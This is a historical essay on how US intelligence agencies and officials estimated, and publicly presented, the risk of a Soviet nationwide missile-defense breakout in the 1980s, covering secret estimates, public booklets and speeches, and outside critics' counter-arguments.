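The Pentagon first published an illustrated book for the public about Soviet forces in September 1981. The second edition, *Soviet Military Power 1983* (1983), repeated a line from the first: "There is nothing hypothetical about the Soviet military machine." The missiles, ships, aircraft and more than 4.9 million men in the Soviet forces were real, but a nationwide missile defense was hypothetical, so officials had to argue about what the Soviet Union might build and how soon.

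The Defense and State Departments made this argument most fully in *Soviet Strategic Defense Programs*, a booklet released in October 1985. A copy is attached to Gershwin's *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense* (1986), a once-secret memo about why the public had taken so little notice. In the preface, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Secretary of State George Shultz complained that people had discussed SDI at length but said comparatively little about Soviet defenses.

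Most of the booklet is about air defenses, bunkers, lasers and the modernization of the Moscow system, and only a few paragraphs are about breakout. In those, the departments argued that large phased-array radars "take years to construct", so having them already might let the Soviet Union build a nationwide defense "rather quickly". They wrote that it was also developing components that would let crews set up an individual site in "a matter of months". With these, it could strengthen the defense of Moscow and protect key targets in the western USSR and east of the Urals by the early 1990s. The departments concluded that the Soviet Union "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory".

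Reagan had used almost the same words that February in a report to Congress on Soviet compliance with arms agreements. They amounted to an accusation that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty's ban on preparing a base for a nationwide defense. But the accusation was based on a pattern of activity, and much of that activity was legal, including modernizing the Moscow system and building early-warning radars on the border.

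In January 1987 Robert Gates, by then the deputy director of central intelligence, repeated the case in a speech to a society of military intelligence professionals. In *The Soviets and SDI*, Gates (1987) used the booklet's date and its phrase about preparing a territorial defense. The booklet had listed six new large radars, including Krasnoyarsk. Gates listed nine, three of them newly detected, and expected the Soviet Union to build one or two more to complete its coverage.

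### The secret estimates

Five weeks before the SDI speech, the Director of Central Intelligence repeated the main judgments of the 1982 estimate to policymakers. These included a date of the late 1980s or early 1990s for a widespread defense and a 10 to 30 percent chance of a breakout.

In April 1985 the Director of Central Intelligence gave the same date, but said significant defenses could be ready by then only if the Soviet Union had already begun some of the necessary preparations. The agencies also disagreed, in a separate volume, about how likely the Soviets were to start deploying these defenses in the next few years.

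The agencies made their largest revision in April 1986, six months after the booklet came out. The Director of Central Intelligence reported that they now put the likelihood of a widespread deployment beginning in the 1980s at roughly 10 percent. They thought Soviet leaders probably saw the near-term military benefits as smaller than the long-term harm of provoking the United States and its allies, who might unite behind SDI. If the Soviet Union did deploy a widespread defense, the agencies thought it was more likely to wait for a new generation of equipment in the early to middle 1990s than to use what it had.

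The DIA's director dissented, as he had in 1982. He thought the chance of abrogation might be higher than the main text implied, because Soviet military doctrine had always called for limiting the damage from a nuclear war. He also saw no reason to assume that the Soviet Union would wait for new equipment.

By December 1988 the agencies no longer gave a date in the early 1990s. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* (1988) concluded that the Soviet Union had developed every component it needed for a widespread defense but was unlikely to deploy one through at least the mid-1990s. New components might enter testing in the next year or two, in which case a new system could be ready for deployment around Moscow or more widely, but no earlier than the late 1990s.

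| Date | Source | When a widespread defense could be ready | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | Director of Central Intelligence (secret) | Late 1980s or early 1990s, if the treaty ended | 10 to 30 percent in the 1980s |
| April 1985 | Director of Central Intelligence (secret) | Late 1980s or early 1990s, if preparations had begun | Views differed |
| October 1985 | Defense–State booklet (public) | Early 1990s | "May be preparing" |
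| April 1986 | Director of Central Intelligence (secret) | Late 1980s or early 1990s, if preparations had begun | About 10 percent in the 1980s |
| January 1987 | Gates (public) | Early 1990s | "May be preparing" |
| December 1988 | CIA (secret) | Late 1990s, for a new system | Unlikely through at least the mid-1990s |

The agencies became less worried for reasons other than trust in Mikhail Gorbachev. They wrote in the same 1988 estimate that his reforms had not yet changed the basic elements of Soviet defense policy, and they advised a "wait-and-see attitude". They seem to have concluded that a breakout was a poor choice even for a government that still intended to be able to fight a nuclear war.

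### Why the date hardly moved

The early-1990s date stayed the same in both the secret estimates and the public statements from 1982 to early 1987, although no sign of a deployment decision had appeared. In 1982 the agencies had said that a later decision would presumably delay every date in their timetable. The table below applies that rule to the nationwide defense with 2,000 launchers. The first row gives the agencies' own dates, and the other two rows add two and four years to them.

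| Soviet decision | Force A (new interior radars needed) | Force B (existing radars enough) | Force C (radar production also fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1993 | 1990–92 | 1988 |
| 1984 | 1995 | 1992–94 | 1990 |
| 1986 | 1997 | 1994–96 | 1992 |

If Soviet leaders had made the decision in 1986 with no earlier preparation, they could have met the early-1990s date only under Force C, which the Air Force's intelligence chief had called implausible. They could not have met the late-1980s date under any of the three forces. The results are similar for the smaller defense of Moscow and the western USSR, which by the same rule would have been ready in 1992 under Force C and between 1993 and 1995 under Force B.

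This explains why the agencies added the condition about preparations in 1985. Their date would otherwise have contradicted their own timetable, so they made the narrower claim that the Soviet Union could have a defense by the early 1990s if it had secretly started some years before.

Keeping the date is defensible because a country that lawfully builds radars and interceptors before a decision shortens the time it would need afterward. A later decision therefore need not delay completion by the same amount. If the Soviet Union completed a year's worth of the necessary work every year, the finishing date would not change.

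But that work had to be on the components holding up the schedule. The projections for Forces B and C were already based on the assumption that the large radars in operation or under construction in 1982 would be enough, so finishing those radars would not bring either schedule forward. The three radars found later improved coverage but did not remove the main bottleneck, the production of engagement radars. In 1986 the Director of Central Intelligence pointed out that the factories supplying the new Moscow system could also support a wider deployment. The clearest overlap was the Gazelle interceptor, which both would use. The agencies did not say in that summary how many Flat Twin engagement radars the Soviet Union had made.

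The modernization of the Moscow system, the one large missile-defense project that analysts could watch, was also running late. In April 1985 they expected it to be complete by about 1987, and the booklet gave the same year that October. By April 1986 the expected date for full operation was 1988, and by December 1988 it was 1989. Work had begun in 1980, so by the last forecast the Soviet Union would have taken about nine years to field 100 launchers and their radars.

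A nationwide program would have had higher priority and launchers that were easier to install, so the Moscow project does not show how fast a nationwide system could have been built. The Moscow delays still gave the agencies some reason to push back the earliest date for a much larger system, but they did not do so until 1988.

The agencies changed their forecasts for lasers more readily. In 1985 the Director of Central Intelligence expected the Soviet Union to test the feasibility of a ground-based laser against missile warheads during the 1980s, and thought an operational weapon unlikely before 2000. By 1988 the agencies expected a prototype only around 2000, if such lasers proved practical at all, and operational systems about ten years later. They based these forecasts on the development program, whose progress they could partly follow. The breakout date depended on a political decision,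 and the absence of that decision in any given year did not prove the date wrong.

### What the public versions left out

The booklet and the Gates speech both gave the early-1990s date without saying that it depended on preparations having already begun. A reader in 1987 would naturally have taken it to mean that the Soviet Union could decide that year and have a widespread defense within about five years. The agencies had not claimed this, and even their fastest 1982 schedule took six years from the decision to a 2,000-launcher defense.

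The phrase about building a site in "a matter of months" could mislead in a similar way, because neither the booklet nor the speech explained that a nationwide defense would still take years.

Both also left out the odds. Readers of the booklet, which said the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a territorial defense, were unlikely to guess that most of the agencies thought a breakout improbable. The wording was consistent with a 10 to 30 percent chance of a breakout, or even a 10 percent one, and a country can also make preparations without ever using them. By the time Gates gave his speech, the agencies had lowered their estimate.

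Secrecy explains only part of this. The percentages were classified, but officials could have said in plain words that they thought a breakout unlikely. Gershwin came close to saying so when he testified about Krasnoyarsk at the June 1985 Senate hearing.

Gates may also have reused parts of the booklet because officials had already cleared them for release. His paragraph on radars and launch sites follows the booklet closely. But another passage in his speech, about the components of the new system and the Moscow production lines, is nearly identical to one in the secret estimate of April 1986. In the estimate, the next sentence gives the date with its condition, and the next paragraph lowers the odds to 10 percent. Whoever drafted the speech had that text or a very similar one, and used the alarming part without the qualifications.

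Gates's speech also left out the agencies' dispute about radars, which they had still not settled in 1986. He said that the radar network "might" allow the Soviet Union to build a nationwide defense "based on these radars", but he did not mention that the CIA had judged in 1982 that such a defense would be easy to overcome. He knew these doubts well, because he had explained some of them to Senator Proxmire after the 1985 hearing. Anyone relying on the speech would have assumed that the DIA and the Army were right about the radars, and that radar construction could therefore give little further warning.

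The public versions were also less frank about how well the defense would work. The departments warned that, if the Soviet Union alone had advanced missile defenses, it might come to believe it could attack "without fear of effective retaliation". To support their account of Soviet strategy, they quoted a 1962 Soviet book that called for destroying essentially every attacking aircraft and missile, and wrote that this strategy still applied. The agencies thought Soviet forces could achieve much less, and in 1986 they judged that Soviet leaders would not have high confidence in their forces' ability to limit damage to the country in a nuclear war. Gates did acknowledge that a nationwide system would have "deficiencies", but did not describe them.

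Some omissions made the threat look smaller. The booklet and the speech both left out the DIA's view that the agencies might be underestimating the chance of a breakout. Both also mentioned only the early 1990s as the date for a possible defense, although the agencies' classified range included the late 1980s.

### Spending and lasers

Some of the most striking numbers officials gave the public had little to do with breakout. Gates said that the Soviet Union had spent nearly $150 billion on strategic defense over ten years, almost 15 times as much as the United States, but he warned that such estimates were not very reliable in absolute terms. Strategic defense included nearly 12,000 anti-aircraft missile launchers, 10,000 air-defense radars, more than 1,200 interceptor aircraft, and shelters for more than 175,000 officials.

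Missile defense was a small part of this spending. In 1982 the agencies had estimated that a Moscow system within the treaty's limits would take about 5 percent of Soviet spending on strategic defense over the following decade. Five percent of Gates's $150 billion total is about $7.5 billion. The two figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the money went to defenses that could not stop a long-range missile. The spending showed that Soviet leaders cared a lot about protecting their territory, which was also the DIA's main argument.

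The booklet was more alarming about lasers than the estimates were. The departments wrote that the Soviet Union could have prototype ground-based lasers for missile defense by the late 1980s. Six months earlier, the agencies had expected only feasibility tests by then, probably with equipment already at the Sary Shagan test range. The departments also said that prototypes of orbiting lasers that could attack satellites could exist by the end of the decade. The agencies saw an even chance of a test in the early 1990s, with one dissenting view that the chance was lower.

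Gates corrected both claims in a 1987 speech. He spoke of feasibility tests for the ground-based laser and moved the date for the satellite weapon to the early 1990s. So officials could adjust public claims to fit the estimates, but Gates left the new odds of a breakout out of the same speech.

### What the public versions had right

The descriptions of Soviet hardware were mostly accurate. The booklet correctly stated that the new Moscow system would have the 100 launchers the treaty allowed. It also described Krasnoyarsk as a radar for detecting and tracking missiles, including for early warning, and did not claim that it was built to manage a battle.

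The departments were also right about Soviet capability, at least judging by the agencies' later estimates. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had developed "a capability" to deploy widespread defenses beyond the treaty limits. By then, after six years of revising their views, the agencies were more confident that the components existed but less worried that Soviet leaders would use them. The public statements conveyed the agencies' confidence about the components well.

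Officials also worded some of their legal claims carefully. They called Krasnoyarsk a definite violation, said the Soviet Union had "probably" broken the rule against testing anti-aircraft equipment as part of a missile defense, and described its work on transportable components only as a potential violation. Readers could easily miss these distinctions in a booklet full of drawings of lasers and aircraft.

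Weinberger and Shultz also argued that SDI would deter the Soviet Union from expanding its defenses in the near term. The agencies reached a similar view in 1986, citing the prospect of a united Western commitment to SDI as a main reason Soviet leaders would hold back. This made the public case somewhat awkward, because officials used the danger of a breakout to win support for SDI, which would itself make a breakout less likely if it worked as a deterrent.

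Soviet Defense Minister Andrei Grechko's statement in the booklet could support either side. Soon after the two countries signed the treaty in 1972, he said it put no limits on research into defending the country against missiles. The departments presented this as a sign of Soviet interest in a national defense. It was also a fair reading of the treaty, which restricted the development, testing and deployment of certain systems but did not ban research. The Reagan administration itself presented SDI as a research program.

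### Gershwin on why the publicity failed

By the fall of 1986, some intelligence officials thought the public campaign had gone badly. William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, and Gates, his deputy, had asked how they might add to the material already released. Lawrence Gershwin, the National Intelligence Officer for Strategic Programs, replied on 16 October. He was responsible for estimates of Soviet nuclear and missile-defense forces, so he knew both the secret judgments and the public versions.

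Gershwin called the effort to publicize Soviet defenses "a general failure". He thought the published material was good and largely complete, and he saw no need to release more, but he said the administration was "simply not using" it or was using it half-heartedly. He wrote that the October 1985 booklet had landed "with a dull thud" and that hardly anyone had mentioned it since. He compared its release to showing a major television commercial only once and then wondering why it had not worked. He had also seen officials do a poor job of giving copies to members of Congress at his classified briefings.

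Gershwin's most recent example was a televised speech Reagan had given three days earlier, on 13 October, the day after his summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik ended in disagreement over SDI. Reagan tried to explain that SDI was important because of Soviet defenses, but according to Gershwin he did little more than mention Krasnoyarsk. Gershwin thought a 1985 speech by the arms control adviser Paul Nitze had made the case much better, and asked why the White House had not had Nitze record it for television.

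He considered several remedies. A second booklet would let the administration avoid admitting that it had wasted the first, but some officials might use it to force the release of more classified material of little value. He also thought the Pentagon "just doesn't have the credibility needed". Reagan could give a speech with charts and photographs, as he had done before on the Soviet military threat. Or Gates and Gershwin could give Congress another unclassified presentation, since journalists and legislators still cited their first one as authoritative and nobody had challenged its credibility.

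Gershwin saw a risk that critics might respond to that last option by accusing them, unfairly in his view, of "politicizing intelligence by selective unclassified release". Three months later Gates gave his speech on Soviet defenses. It may have been partly a response to the memo, although he gave it alone and to an audience outside Congress. Given what the speech left out, the accusation would have had some basis.

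Gershwin's explanation of the failure is plausible but poorly supported. He offered no surveys or other evidence of what the public had read or believed, and he judged the campaign mainly by how little officials repeated it. He also did not consider whether the content was part of the problem, though his own evidence suggests it might have been. The first Gates and Gershwin presentation, which he thought was very successful, was evidently their testimony at the June 1985 hearing, where Gershwin had cautioned against reading too much into Krasnoyarsk. The intelligence officials may have been more credible than the Pentagon partly because they admitted what they did not know.

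His claim that the released material was "largely fully descriptive" is true of what the Soviet Union was doing, but not of what the agencies expected it to do next, the part that had changed most in the six months before he wrote. He also said that an unrelated item awaiting release, on the Soviet acquisition of Western technology, needed "a tougher tone". He was thinking about how to persuade people, and a lower estimate of the danger would not have helped him do that.

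### The case that officials were too cautious

Some people outside government thought even the public statements understated the danger. Heritage Foundation authors, for example, argued that the Soviet Union might be hiding stockpiles of missile-defense components. The DIA's dissents gave this view some support within the government, because the agency's director thought the Soviet Union had strong reasons to deploy and did not need to wait for better equipment.

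Engagement-radar production was the main bottleneck in the 1982 timetable. If the Soviet Union had already stockpiled enough Flat Twin radars in secret, it could have moved from something like Force B to something like Force C and finished a 2,000-launcher defense two to four years sooner. Satellites would have had trouble finding such a stockpile.

The size of the stockpile would depend on how well a Flat Twin worked alone. In the earlier invented example with 100 sites, the Soviet Union would have to hide 100 radars if one per site was enough, and 400 if each site needed four. Stockpiles were therefore a greater worry for people who rated the Flat Twin highly.

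With a stockpile, crews would still have had to prepare the sites and install the launchers in view of US satellites. Even under Force C, that would have given the United States about three years' warning before a 2,000-launcher defense was finished, enough time to begin adding warheads to existing missiles.

In 1987 the United States found that the Soviet Union had moved Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radar equipment to Gomel, in what is now Belarus. Gomel was neither a permitted missile-defense area nor a test range, and in December the Reagan administration declared the move a violation of the ABM Treaty. The case supported fears of a breakout because it showed that the radars could leave the test range, and a widespread defense would use these same components.

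The equipment at Gomel was weak evidence that the Soviets had begun deploying a widespread missile defense. It was a small fraction of what even one region would need, and there were no launchers or interceptors with it. It also did not show that factories were producing the radars in large numbers. The agencies knew about Gomel when they wrote their December 1988 estimate, and they still judged a widespread deployment unlikely.

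The stockpile argument had the same weakness as General Thomas's claim in 1967 that unidentified radars might be supporting the Tallinn system. Because the components would be indoors, their absence from satellite photographs was weak evidence against a stockpile, and almost any factory might be making them. Supporters of the argument could point to real gaps in US knowledge, but to show that the danger was growing they needed signs that were harder to hide, such as crews training at prepared sites, new defenses around the border radars or a rise in interceptor testing. The agencies had been looking for evidence of a widespread deployment since 1982, and in 1988 they still said that the Soviet Union could carry one out but probably would not.

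## Outside critics and their counter-estimates

Many scientists and arms control advocates outside the government thought officials had exaggerated the danger of a Soviet breakout. They argued that a nationwide defense would take too long to build and would fail against a large attack. They also thought that Soviet leaders had little reason to want one and that the United States could respond in time. They could not read the secret estimates, so they mostly argued against the public claims, though some of their best evidence came from officials' testimony to Congress. The declassified estimates show that the agencies had already accepted parts of the critics' argument.

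### How fast the Soviet Union could build

According to the National Academies, critics of SDI saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union could rapidly deploy defenses of large areas in the near or intermediate term. They could point to the Moscow system, a single site with 100 launchers that took the Soviet Union about 12 years to modernize, counting from the first work on the Pushkino radar in 1978. A breakout would have used simpler launchers, but a larger system would also have required connecting and testing more radars, computers and interceptors.

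A 1978 US government report on treaty compliance was more specific. It said that one site with the new transportable radars would take about half a year to build and that a nationwide system would take years.

One of the most useful counter-estimates came from inside the government. In 1988 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran SDI, estimated that if the ABM Treaty ended immediately, the Soviet Union would need until after 2000 to build a nationwide defense with thousands of interceptors. The office had little reason to play down the Soviet threat, which helped to justify its program.

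This estimate is closer to the 1982 timetable than it first appears. Moving the assumed Soviet decision from 1982 to 1988 adds six years to each of the agencies' completion dates:

| Deployment | Force A (new interior radars needed) | Force B (existing radars enough) | Force C (radar production also fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 launchers nationwide | 1999 | 1996–98 | 1994 |
| 3,500 launchers nationwide | 2006 | 2001–05 | 1997 |

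The SDI office's date fits the larger deployment under Forces A and B. It conflicts with Force C's schedule for either deployment, but the Air Force's intelligence chief had already called that schedule implausible in 1982. The critics' objection is therefore strongest against the fastest schedule and against public statements that left out the years needed for a whole system.

Critics had stronger evidence about engagement radars, the main bottleneck in Force B. US intelligence had seen only three Flat Twins and three Pawn Shops, all at test ranges until the Soviet Union moved some of the equipment in 1987. A nationwide defense would have needed at least one Flat Twin at every site. In 1988 a Pentagon spokesman said there was no evidence that Soviet factories were mass-producing missile-defense radars or interceptors beyond what Moscow's defense needed.

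The spokesman also said there was no evidence of tests linking the Flat Twin or Pawn Shop to the new early-warning radars. This counted against the view of the DIA and the Army that those radars could support a nationwide defense, because Soviet crews would have needed to practice passing tracking data to the launch sites if their commanders had planned to use the radars that way.

John Pike and Jonathan Rich reviewed the Reagan administration's accusations in *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), written for the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied on arms control. They called the Krasnoyarsk radar a "very marginal addition" to the Soviet ability to break out quickly. In a real breakout, they argued, the Soviet Union would also be building radars better suited to battle management, and would probably try harder to hide the work. Krasnoyarsk still needed several years of construction,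 which left time to negotiate.

The critics were right about the time, but probably wrong about the radar's purpose. They thought it would direct weapons against satellites, and that it was so badly placed for early warning that "late warning radar" would be a better name. Vitaly Katayev's internal Soviet note of 1986 indicates that it was for early warning. This mistake barely weakens their argument about breakout, since an early-warning radar would also have added little by itself. Their point about missing battle-management radars is weaker, because it would not have persuaded anyone who thought the border radars were already good enough.

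### How well the defense would work

Critics also argued that a Soviet nationwide defense would rely on much the same technology as the abandoned Safeguard system, and that simple countermeasures could defeat it. In 1987 Lawrence Woodruff, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear forces, told a House committee that a small number of Minuteman missiles with good chaff and decoys could get through the Moscow defense, and that this would cost far less than the Soviet Union had spent building it.

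Critics were equally doubtful about anti-aircraft missiles, including the SA-X-12, later called the SA-12, which the agencies had disagreed about in 1982. The fastest target it later faced in tests was the SS-12, a battlefield missile with a range of about 900 kilometers and only half the top speed of the slowest US strategic missile. The SA-12 reportedly hit its target once in 20 tests. Both the target's speed and the test record support the Air Force and Navy dissent.

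The agencies had conceded the main point about large attacks, since they did not expect Soviet leaders to have much confidence in their defenses against a full-scale US strike. The DIA's director disagreed in the CIA's 1982 estimate. He thought the Soviet Union would deploy enough interceptors to make its leaders more confident that their most valuable targets would survive even such a strike.

The critics' case is harder to make if a Soviet first strike has weakened the US retaliation. Michael Lewis, in a 1985 article in The Christian Science Monitor, cited an administration fear that such a strike would leave the United States with only 2,800 warheads. If all of them were on missiles and every Soviet interceptor destroyed one warhead, a defense with 2,000 launchers would let 800 through, while one with 3,500 could in principle stop them all. If only half the interceptors succeeded, 1,800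 warheads would get past the smaller defense and 1,050 past the larger one.

These figures greatly favor the defense. Many interceptors would be out of range of the attack, some US warheads would arrive on bombers, and decoys would draw fire. Hundreds of warheads would still be enough to devastate Soviet cities. But the defense might save some military targets, especially if the retaliation was badly coordinated. The agencies thought Soviet leaders would value that protection.

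A Soviet defense could also have worked better against smaller nuclear powers. The agencies expected Soviet leaders to consider the growing British, French and Chinese missile forces, and the Federation of American Scientists warned that an unrestricted Soviet defense could threaten the British and French ones. Lewis had suggested that Krasnoyarsk was meant to help protect Soviet land-based missiles, and he thought it could do that even though it could not protect cities. A defense that failed in an all-out war might therefore still have some military value.

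Critics of SDI sometimes accepted that a poor defense could be dangerous. According to the National Academies, they warned that a country with a nationwide defense might believe it could handle a weak retaliation after striking first, however well the defense actually worked. The agencies had a similar fear about the Soviet Union. Pike and Rich also warned that without the treaty, US submarine missiles could become "theoretically vulnerable" to a Soviet defense built from new radars and existing anti-aircraft missiles. This was a good reason to keep the treaty, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a defense would be useless.

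### Soviet motives

Critics thought a breakout would cost the Soviet Union a great deal and gain it little, because the United States would respond with more capable weapons. The agencies had said much the same in 1982, and saw no sign that Soviet leaders were unhappy with combining arms control with a military buildup.

Critics put more emphasis on cost. In 1987 the CIA told Congress that the Soviets had spent an estimated $150 billion on strategic defense over ten years, of which only about $6 billion, excluding research, went to missile defense. If a 2,000-launcher defense had taken 25 percent of that total, the share the agencies projected in 1982, it would have cost about $38 billion, roughly six times as much. This rough comparison suggests that a breakout would have required a very large increase in missile-defense spending.

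By the end of the decade, senior officials were making this argument too. General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 1988 that the Defense Department was "not predicting" a breakout. A year later he said there were more and more signs that the Soviet economy could not support an arms race in defenses. Paul Wolfowitz, the undersecretary of defense for policy, called a breakout unlikely for at least five years.

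The Bush administration repeated the public accusation in February 1990, after these judgments and after the Soviet Union had promised to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar. It said that Soviet activities, taken together, suggested the country might be preparing a territorial defense, but acknowledged that the demolition and other Soviet concessions could change its view.

Critics writing in 1990 had a large advantage over the analysts of 1982, who could not have known how far Soviet policy would change. The case against a breakout was weaker when Brezhnev was in power and the economic crisis was less obvious. Even then, the agencies judged that the treaty served Soviet interests.

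Some defenders of the official warnings relied on the long history of Soviet interest in missile defense. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, traced that interest to the late 1940s. This history shows a lasting commitment to research, but the Soviet Union had done that research for decades without deploying a nationwide defense.

Another Heritage analyst, Holmes (1986), argued in *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* that Soviet leaders had signed the treaty partly because the United States would probably have beaten them in a missile-defense race. He thought they had since moved ahead in some technologies that could be ready soon, including certain radars and lasers. But he accepted that the United States still led in microelectronics, sensors and fast data processing, which a defense would need to tell warheads from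 decoys. Moscow therefore still had the same reason to avoid a race.

### What the United States could have fielded, and how fast

The cheapest US response was to make existing missiles harder to stop. Outside the atmosphere, light objects travel on the same paths as heavy ones. A missile can inflate a foil balloon around its warhead and release dozens of empty balloons beside it, so the defender's radar detects many similar targets. It can also release chaff, wires that can each reflect as much radar energy as a warhead.

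These light objects fall behind the warheads during reentry, so US engineers had tested decoys with small rockets to keep up their speed, and others that broadcast signals to look larger on radar. They had also spent more than two decades flight-testing warheads that steer during reentry, which makes their paths hard to predict. Another project was to make such warheads home in on the defender's radars.

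According to the National Academies, Robert McNamara preferred MIRVs to decoys in the 1960s because decoys might fail, while enough real warheads would certainly overwhelm the defenses of the time. Decoys that work at low altitude also have to be heavier, and past a certain weight it makes more sense to carry another warhead.

Bombers and cruise missiles could bypass a missile defense. In 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Congress that 90 percent of US cruise missiles could get through Soviet air defenses. They would arrive too late to clear a path for the first ballistic missiles but could still be used to retaliate.

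Critics said that the United States would have ample time to do all this. Their claim can be checked against the 1982 timetable. The last column shows how long the US response could take and still be ready when the 2,000-launcher defense is complete, assuming that the first extra launchers appear in 1985 and that the United States takes a year to recognize the breakout.

| Schedule | Time from first extra launchers to completion | Longest response time |
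|---|---|---|
| Force A | 8 years | 7 years |
| Force B | 5 to 7 years | 4 to 6 years |
| Force C | 3 years | 2 years |

The original MIRV program took six years, but installing decoys of an existing design on existing missiles should have been faster. In 1987, Woodruff described chaff and decoys as if the United States could already use them, and he said it had newer devices to counter a larger or more advanced defense. If crews could have installed enough of them within two years, the critics were right even under the fastest schedule. Even a partial response would have helped, because the Soviet defense would have been incomplete for most of this time.

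The United States was not preparing very urgently for a Soviet breakout. By 1988 the Pentagon had cut a program to put penetration aids on Minuteman missiles, and that year George Bush named it in a presidential debate as one of the few weapons he would cut. For fiscal year 1991 his administration requested $100 million for its main penetration-aids research program, about 2 percent of its request for SDI research.

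Critics took the cuts as proof that officials did not really fear a breakout. That inference is fair, but the cuts also weakened the critics' own claim that the United States could respond quickly, because a decoy that has worked in tests still has to be produced and installed on missiles. Another reason for caution is that Frank Carlucci warned in 1988 that countering an actual nationwide defense would take a much larger effort.

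The form of the response was less disputed. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger told Reagan that even a "probable" Soviet territorial defense would require more offensive weapons and better ways of getting them through. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’* described a missile-defense study published that year by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. The study warned that without limits on defenses, each side would have a strong incentive to build more offensive weapons, unless both were convinced that they could not afford to counter the other's defenses. The United States could probably have preserved its ability to retaliate, but the arms race would have grown.

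Intelligence officials disagreed about whether the prospect of such a response would discourage the Soviet Union from deploying missile defenses. The main text of the CIA's 1982 estimate said that advanced maneuvering warheads could make Soviet leaders less interested in deploying the defenses they were then developing. The DIA's director thought US countermeasures would have little effect on the decision to deploy and would encourage Soviet leaders to improve the system.

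### An American defense as a hedge

Holmes wanted the United States to prepare a missile defense of its own. He proposed putting 100 interceptors at the old Safeguard site near Grand Forks, which the treaty allowed. The interceptors, called ERIS, were then under study and would hit warheads in space. Using information from the defense contractor Lockheed, he wrote that the site could partly defend all of North America by the early 1990s for $3.5 billion. He saw it as the first part of a nationwide system.

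The North Dakota site would have given the United States working production lines and some experience, as the Moscow site had given the Soviet Union. Critics accepted that this would let the United States expand its defenses faster after a Soviet breakout, but they doubted that the site would protect much. The curve of the Earth would hide many submarine-launched missiles from its radar. William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, concluded in 1988 that a single site could not defend against such missiles west of the Sierra Nevada or east of the Appalachians, where most Americans lived. One large Soviet submarine could carry 200 warheads, twice the number of interceptors at the site.

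Critics also questioned how much experience the site would provide. For safety reasons, the United States would not fire test missiles toward North Dakota or launch interceptors from there. A complete test system at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific would allow both, and it would also require production lines. Another proposal was to ban missile defenses entirely, which would have removed the Moscow system and, with it, the easiest way for the Soviets to build a larger one. Soviet negotiators had raised the idea informally.

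A more basic problem was that the Grand Forks site would do little about the danger Holmes described. He feared that a Soviet first strike would destroy much of the US force and that a nationwide Soviet defense would stop much of the rest. Interceptors at Grand Forks might save a few US missiles from the first strike, but unlike decoys and extra warheads, they would not help the surviving missiles reach their targets.

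The contractor McDonnell Douglas argued that covering the whole country would take at least six sites and 800 interceptors, which would have required amending the treaty. Critics objected that both countries would then have the radars and command networks for a much larger defense and would only need to add interceptors. The Pentagon had used the same reasoning to warn about Soviet radars, since radars take longer to build than interceptors. Critics evidently accepted this reasoning and disagreed with the Pentagon mainly about whether radars designed for early warning were good enough to count toward such a defense.

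Some supporters of missile defense also recognized the need for better offensive weapons. Hoffman (1983), in *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, reported on a panel of outside experts that the Pentagon had asked to study the role of defenses. The panel thought the United States should be ready to deploy advanced defenses in case the Soviet Union did so unilaterally. It also recommended measures to help US missiles penetrate Soviet defenses, especially in the near term. Its near-term advice was therefore close to that of the critics, though it took the danger much more seriously.

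### The defenders' replies

Holmes worried that the Soviet Union might be hiding interceptors and radars in warehouses. The Pentagon found no mass production in 1988, but that could not rule out a hidden stockpile. Even so, a stockpile would be useful only if crews knew how to operate it and commanders trusted it.

By 1990 the Soviet Union had dismantled one of the three Flat Twins and every Pawn Shop that US intelligence had seen, and analysts had noticed little other recent activity involving either radar. A government planning to rely on scores of hidden Flat Twins would probably have tested them more. This is good evidence about Soviet plans at the end of the decade, but it does not settle what an analyst should have thought in 1982 or 1983, when the radars were newer.

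Other supporters thought even a mediocre Soviet defense would cause serious trouble. Hoffman argued that Soviet work on air and missile defenses would make the United States increasingly unsure whether its missiles could get through without countermeasures. He thought this mattered more because the Soviet Union was also protecting its leaders and forces in shelters. The agencies had similarly argued in 1982 that even if US studies showed the United States could defeat a widespread defense, an attack would become harder to plan and its results less certain.

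This reply is better than the argument about stockpiles because it does not depend on anything hidden. However, Soviet leaders would have been uncertain too. The critics in the National Academies' account expected each government to see the faults in its own defense and exaggerate the strength of the other's. If so, a Soviet defense would have done more to push the United States to build weapons than to make Soviet leaders willing to risk a war. These critics still thought that each side might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

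The last reply, which the agencies had also made in 1982, was that a small chance of a disaster can justify precautions. This is a sound argument for being prepared, but it does not make a breakout more likely or show which precaution to choose.

The $3.5 billion that Holmes wanted for Grand Forks would have paid for 35 years of research on penetration aids at the 1991 rate. Putting the aids on missiles would have cost much more than research, so the real difference in cost between the two precautions would have been smaller. But penetration aids dealt more directly with the danger that US missiles would fail to get through, and the United States could improve them without changing the treaty.

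Leaving the treaty to build a larger American defense would have been a much riskier precaution. If the agencies' 1982 judgment was right, leaving would almost certainly have led the Soviet Union to build the defense that the United States was trying to guard against.

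## What the Soviet Union was building, as later records show

After 1989 some officials who had worked on Soviet missile defense gave interviews or published memoirs, and a few of their papers reached archives abroad. The most useful papers belonged to Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee adviser who wrote in 1986 that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the treaty. He kept copies of official documents and his own notes, which are now at the Hoover Institution. Pavel Podvig used them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* (2017) to trace the Soviet programs of the 1980s. He also interviewed participants, including Nikolai Detinov, who had written, with Aleksandr Savel'yev, an insider's account of Soviet arms control decisions.

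Historians can now check several things that US analysts had to estimate, such as how long large radars took to build and whether the Soviet Union was producing the radars for a nationwide defense.

### The delays at Moscow

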